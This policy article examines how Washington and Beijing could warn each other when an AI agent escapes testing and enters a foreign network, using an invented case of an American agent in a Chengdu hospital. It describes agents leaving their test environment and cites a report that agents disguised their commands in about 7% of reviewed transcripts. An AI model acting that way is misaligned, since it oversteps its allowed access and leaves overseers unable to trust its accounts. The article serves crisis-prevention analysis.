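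Access is probably a better trigger for a first warning than harm, because nobody knows in the first hours how much harm an agent will do. A threshold based on harm could delay the message until the hospital has already shut down. The amount of harm could instead determine how far up the message goes. Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

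### Getting a warning out of the company

A government cannot share information about incidents that its companies have not reported to it. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on the threshold for telling each other.

Neither country's existing reporting rules fit this purpose very well. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an agent that only reads files on a foreign portal. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, but they were written for the victims of break-ins. It is much less clear whether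 a Chinese developer whose agent entered a foreign network would have to report it.

American companies already share some information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model abilities through the Frontier Model Forum, according to material NIST has published online. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, so its members could know about an incident before either government did. A reporting duty would also need to treat honest mistakes leniently. A company that expects a fine for every escaped agent will want its lawyers to review the facts before it reports, which will delay the warning to the other country's hospital.

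Somebody then has to run the line between the governments.

| Who could run it | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team | They meet often and can commit their governments | They have few technical staff, and a trade dispute could interrupt contact |
| CAISI and a Chinese testing body | They understand the models | CAISI has little authority and China has no clear counterpart |
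| CISA and China's computer emergency team | They are used to urgent reports of break-ins | CISA has lost staff, and the Chinese team publishes accusations against the NSA |
| The two militaries | They already have a telephone link | A company's accident would look like a military matter |

The first row is the current arrangement for the dialogue. After the May summit, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical reason for it in the trade teams' relatively frequent and stable channel. But frequent meetings don't provide round-the-clock staffing. Triolo expects the incident channel to need its own technical staff, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

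Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a way to combine these bodies. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee smaller groups that include technical, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The groups would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss encounters at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

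Routine use of the channel matters because it can reveal faults, such as a wrong telephone number, before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The two sides could build this habit with little effort by sending a test message every day and rehearsing an invented accident twice a year. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* similarly suggests a working group that begins with easy information sharing and moves on to closer technical cooperation.

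### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model. At midnight one of the agents leaves the test network and enters the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, which it treats as part of the exercise. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

At 6 a.m. the developer's monitors flag traffic to an address outside the test. Engineers stop the run and try to find out where else the agent went. They cannot rely on the agent's own account. AND Magazine reports that after the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators found agents disguising their commands in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The developer therefore needs records that the agent could not alter. No one has notified China yet, but the hospital may already have noticed an intruder using American servers.

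At 8 a.m. the developer calls a duty officer in Washington. The officer has to confirm that the network is in China and find out whether an American agency is also in it, which the developer cannot know. If the NSA were using the hospital's computers to reach another target, a warning would send Chinese technicians looking for intruders, and they might find the NSA too. The agency would then have a reason to delay the message. This problem has no clean solution, but the officer could at least limit the assurance to the agent described in the message rather than vouch for everything the United States does in Chinese networks.

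The first message goes out at 10 a.m. It gives the hospital's network addresses, the time the agent entered and the time the developer stopped the test, and states that no government agency directed the agent. It leaves out the model's name and how the agent got in. The message confirms to Beijing that an American model can leave a test and enter a real hospital's network by itself, which was already widely known after July 2026. It also reveals that an American company now has records of a security weakness in a Chinese hospital.

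The Chinese duty officer should reply only that the message has arrived. If the officer added that the hospital had spotted the agent at 3 a.m., or had missed it, Washington would learn how good the hospital's monitoring is.

Beijing now has to decide whether to believe the message, because an intelligence service could send the same one to cover an attack. Technicians can check whether the activity stopped at the stated time and whether it touched any machine that the Americans left off the list. The timing is also evidence if the hospital had noticed nothing before the warning, because a real attacker would have wanted to keep the intrusion hidden.

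Suppose Chinese investigators initially see a 40% chance that an incident was an accident. They think Washington would send a prompt warning after 70% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. A warning would raise their estimate to 82%, while silence would lower it to 18%. But if American developers notice escapes so slowly that only 15% of accidents lead to a prompt warning, a warning would raise the estimate to just 50%. Good monitoring inside American companies would therefore make American warnings easier for China to believe.

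On the second day the hospital wants to know how the agent got in. If it used a default password, Washington can say so and reveal almost nothing. If it used a zero-day in software that American hospitals also run, a full explanation would show Beijing how to break into them. Washington could instead tell the software's maker and advise the hospital to disconnect the affected service until a patch is ready. But even that advice would reveal which product has the flaw, making the flaw easier to find.

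A week later, Beijing asks for the complete record of the agent's actions. This is the most sensitive request because such records can reveal attack methods. The developer could hand over only the part about the hospital. If the first message included a digital fingerprint of that part, Beijing could confirm that nobody had edited it since.

The fingerprint would not prove that the record was accurate when it was written, so Chinese investigators would have to compare the record with the hospital's machines. Finding a backdoor that the record left out would be strong evidence of a disguised attack, though a careless developer could also have missed it.

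### The same accident in reverse

If a Chinese developer's agent entered a hospital's network in Ohio, Beijing would face the same questions about its own intelligence services, and the Ministry of State Security might have the same reason to delay. The American side would have more trouble keeping the incident quiet, because the hospital would probably be private and its managers might have to tell patients and insurers. A member of Congress could also call it an attack before technicians had finished investigating. US officials would then have to weigh a confidential message from Beijing against a public accusation.

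The message would reveal less if the developer had published the model's weights, because CAISI could already test the model. But open weights make it harder to decide who should send the warning. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving "its" models. If a company in Brazil downloaded a Chinese model and lost control of it, Beijing might learn about the Ohio break-in from the news. The two governments could avoid this by making the country where the agent was running responsible for sending the warning, and dealing with third countries later.

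### Would anyone answer?

Crisis calls between Washington and Beijing have a discouraging record. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing in China. American officials struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese counterparts, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. Diplomats in Beijing eventually settled the matter with a carefully worded letter.

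The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official on Asia, said American calls on the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined, saying the shooting had not created the right atmosphere.

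China's leaders may need time to agree on a position before anyone answers a crisis call. Chinese officers have long complained that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. But calls sometimes get through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack.

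An AI warning requires less of the receiver than the calls of 2001 and 2023 did. Austin wanted a conversation with a government that considered itself the injured party, whereas a hospital warning only has to reach someone who will read it. It is harder to know whether either government would send one. China said only after the balloon became public that it was a civilian airship blown off course, and Washington insisted that it was for spying. A government that explained an AI incident only after being accused could easily meet the same disbelief.

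The Cold War hotline had a better record. Ruhl (2024) recalls in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare) that before 1963 the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would not stop on the way. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct link for written messages. Their leaders later used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and during the Six Day War in June 1967, when President Johnson explained that American aircraft were flying towards a US ship that Israel had attacked, and were not joining the war.

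Operators tested the Moscow-Washington hotline every hour, so both sides knew it worked. Both governments also wanted to use it, because each believed a misunderstanding could destroy its country within an hour. An escaped AI agent in a hospital is frightening, but it does not create the same pressure to answer.

In a closer precedent, the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to warn each other about cyber incidents through centres that already exchanged notices about missiles. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to complain about interference in the American election. Moscow received the message but did not accept the charge, which shows that a reliable channel does not guarantee agreement about what happened.

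### False alarms, cover stories and spying

Frequent false alerts could teach the receiver to ignore the channel. Suppose American developers see 500 possible AI escapes into foreign networks a year and only five are real. A quick check that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about 14 warnings, about ten of them false. A second check that removed nine-tenths of the false warnings would leave about one, but might take another day. The governments could reduce this problem by labelling early messages "possible" and following up with "confirmed" or "withdrawn".

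Another worry is that a government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call it an accident. It could make the same claim without a channel, but a formal warning would put specific claims on record for the victim to check. A country whose power companies had already suffered two such "accidents" would also not believe a third claim.

Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. It might send vague warnings to see what the other admits to having noticed, or ask for technical details that it does not need. A fixed form that includes an acknowledgement with no information about the receiver's systems would limit this. Developers will still be careful about what goes into the form. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security controls, to avoid helping attackers. Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges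 of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

Some American critics worry less about the channel than about what might follow it. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on AI, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. But it includes crisis channels among the goals that would not hold back American developers. A duty to report accidents does burden companies, but much less than a limit on what they may build would.

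Beijing also has reason to hesitate, because each time it warned Washington about a Chinese agent, it would be officially admitting that a Chinese model had broken into an American network. Washington is already considering wider restrictions on Chinese models. It could make it easier for Beijing to report an accident by promising not to use the alerts as grounds for sanctions or bans, but the promise would not bind Congress.
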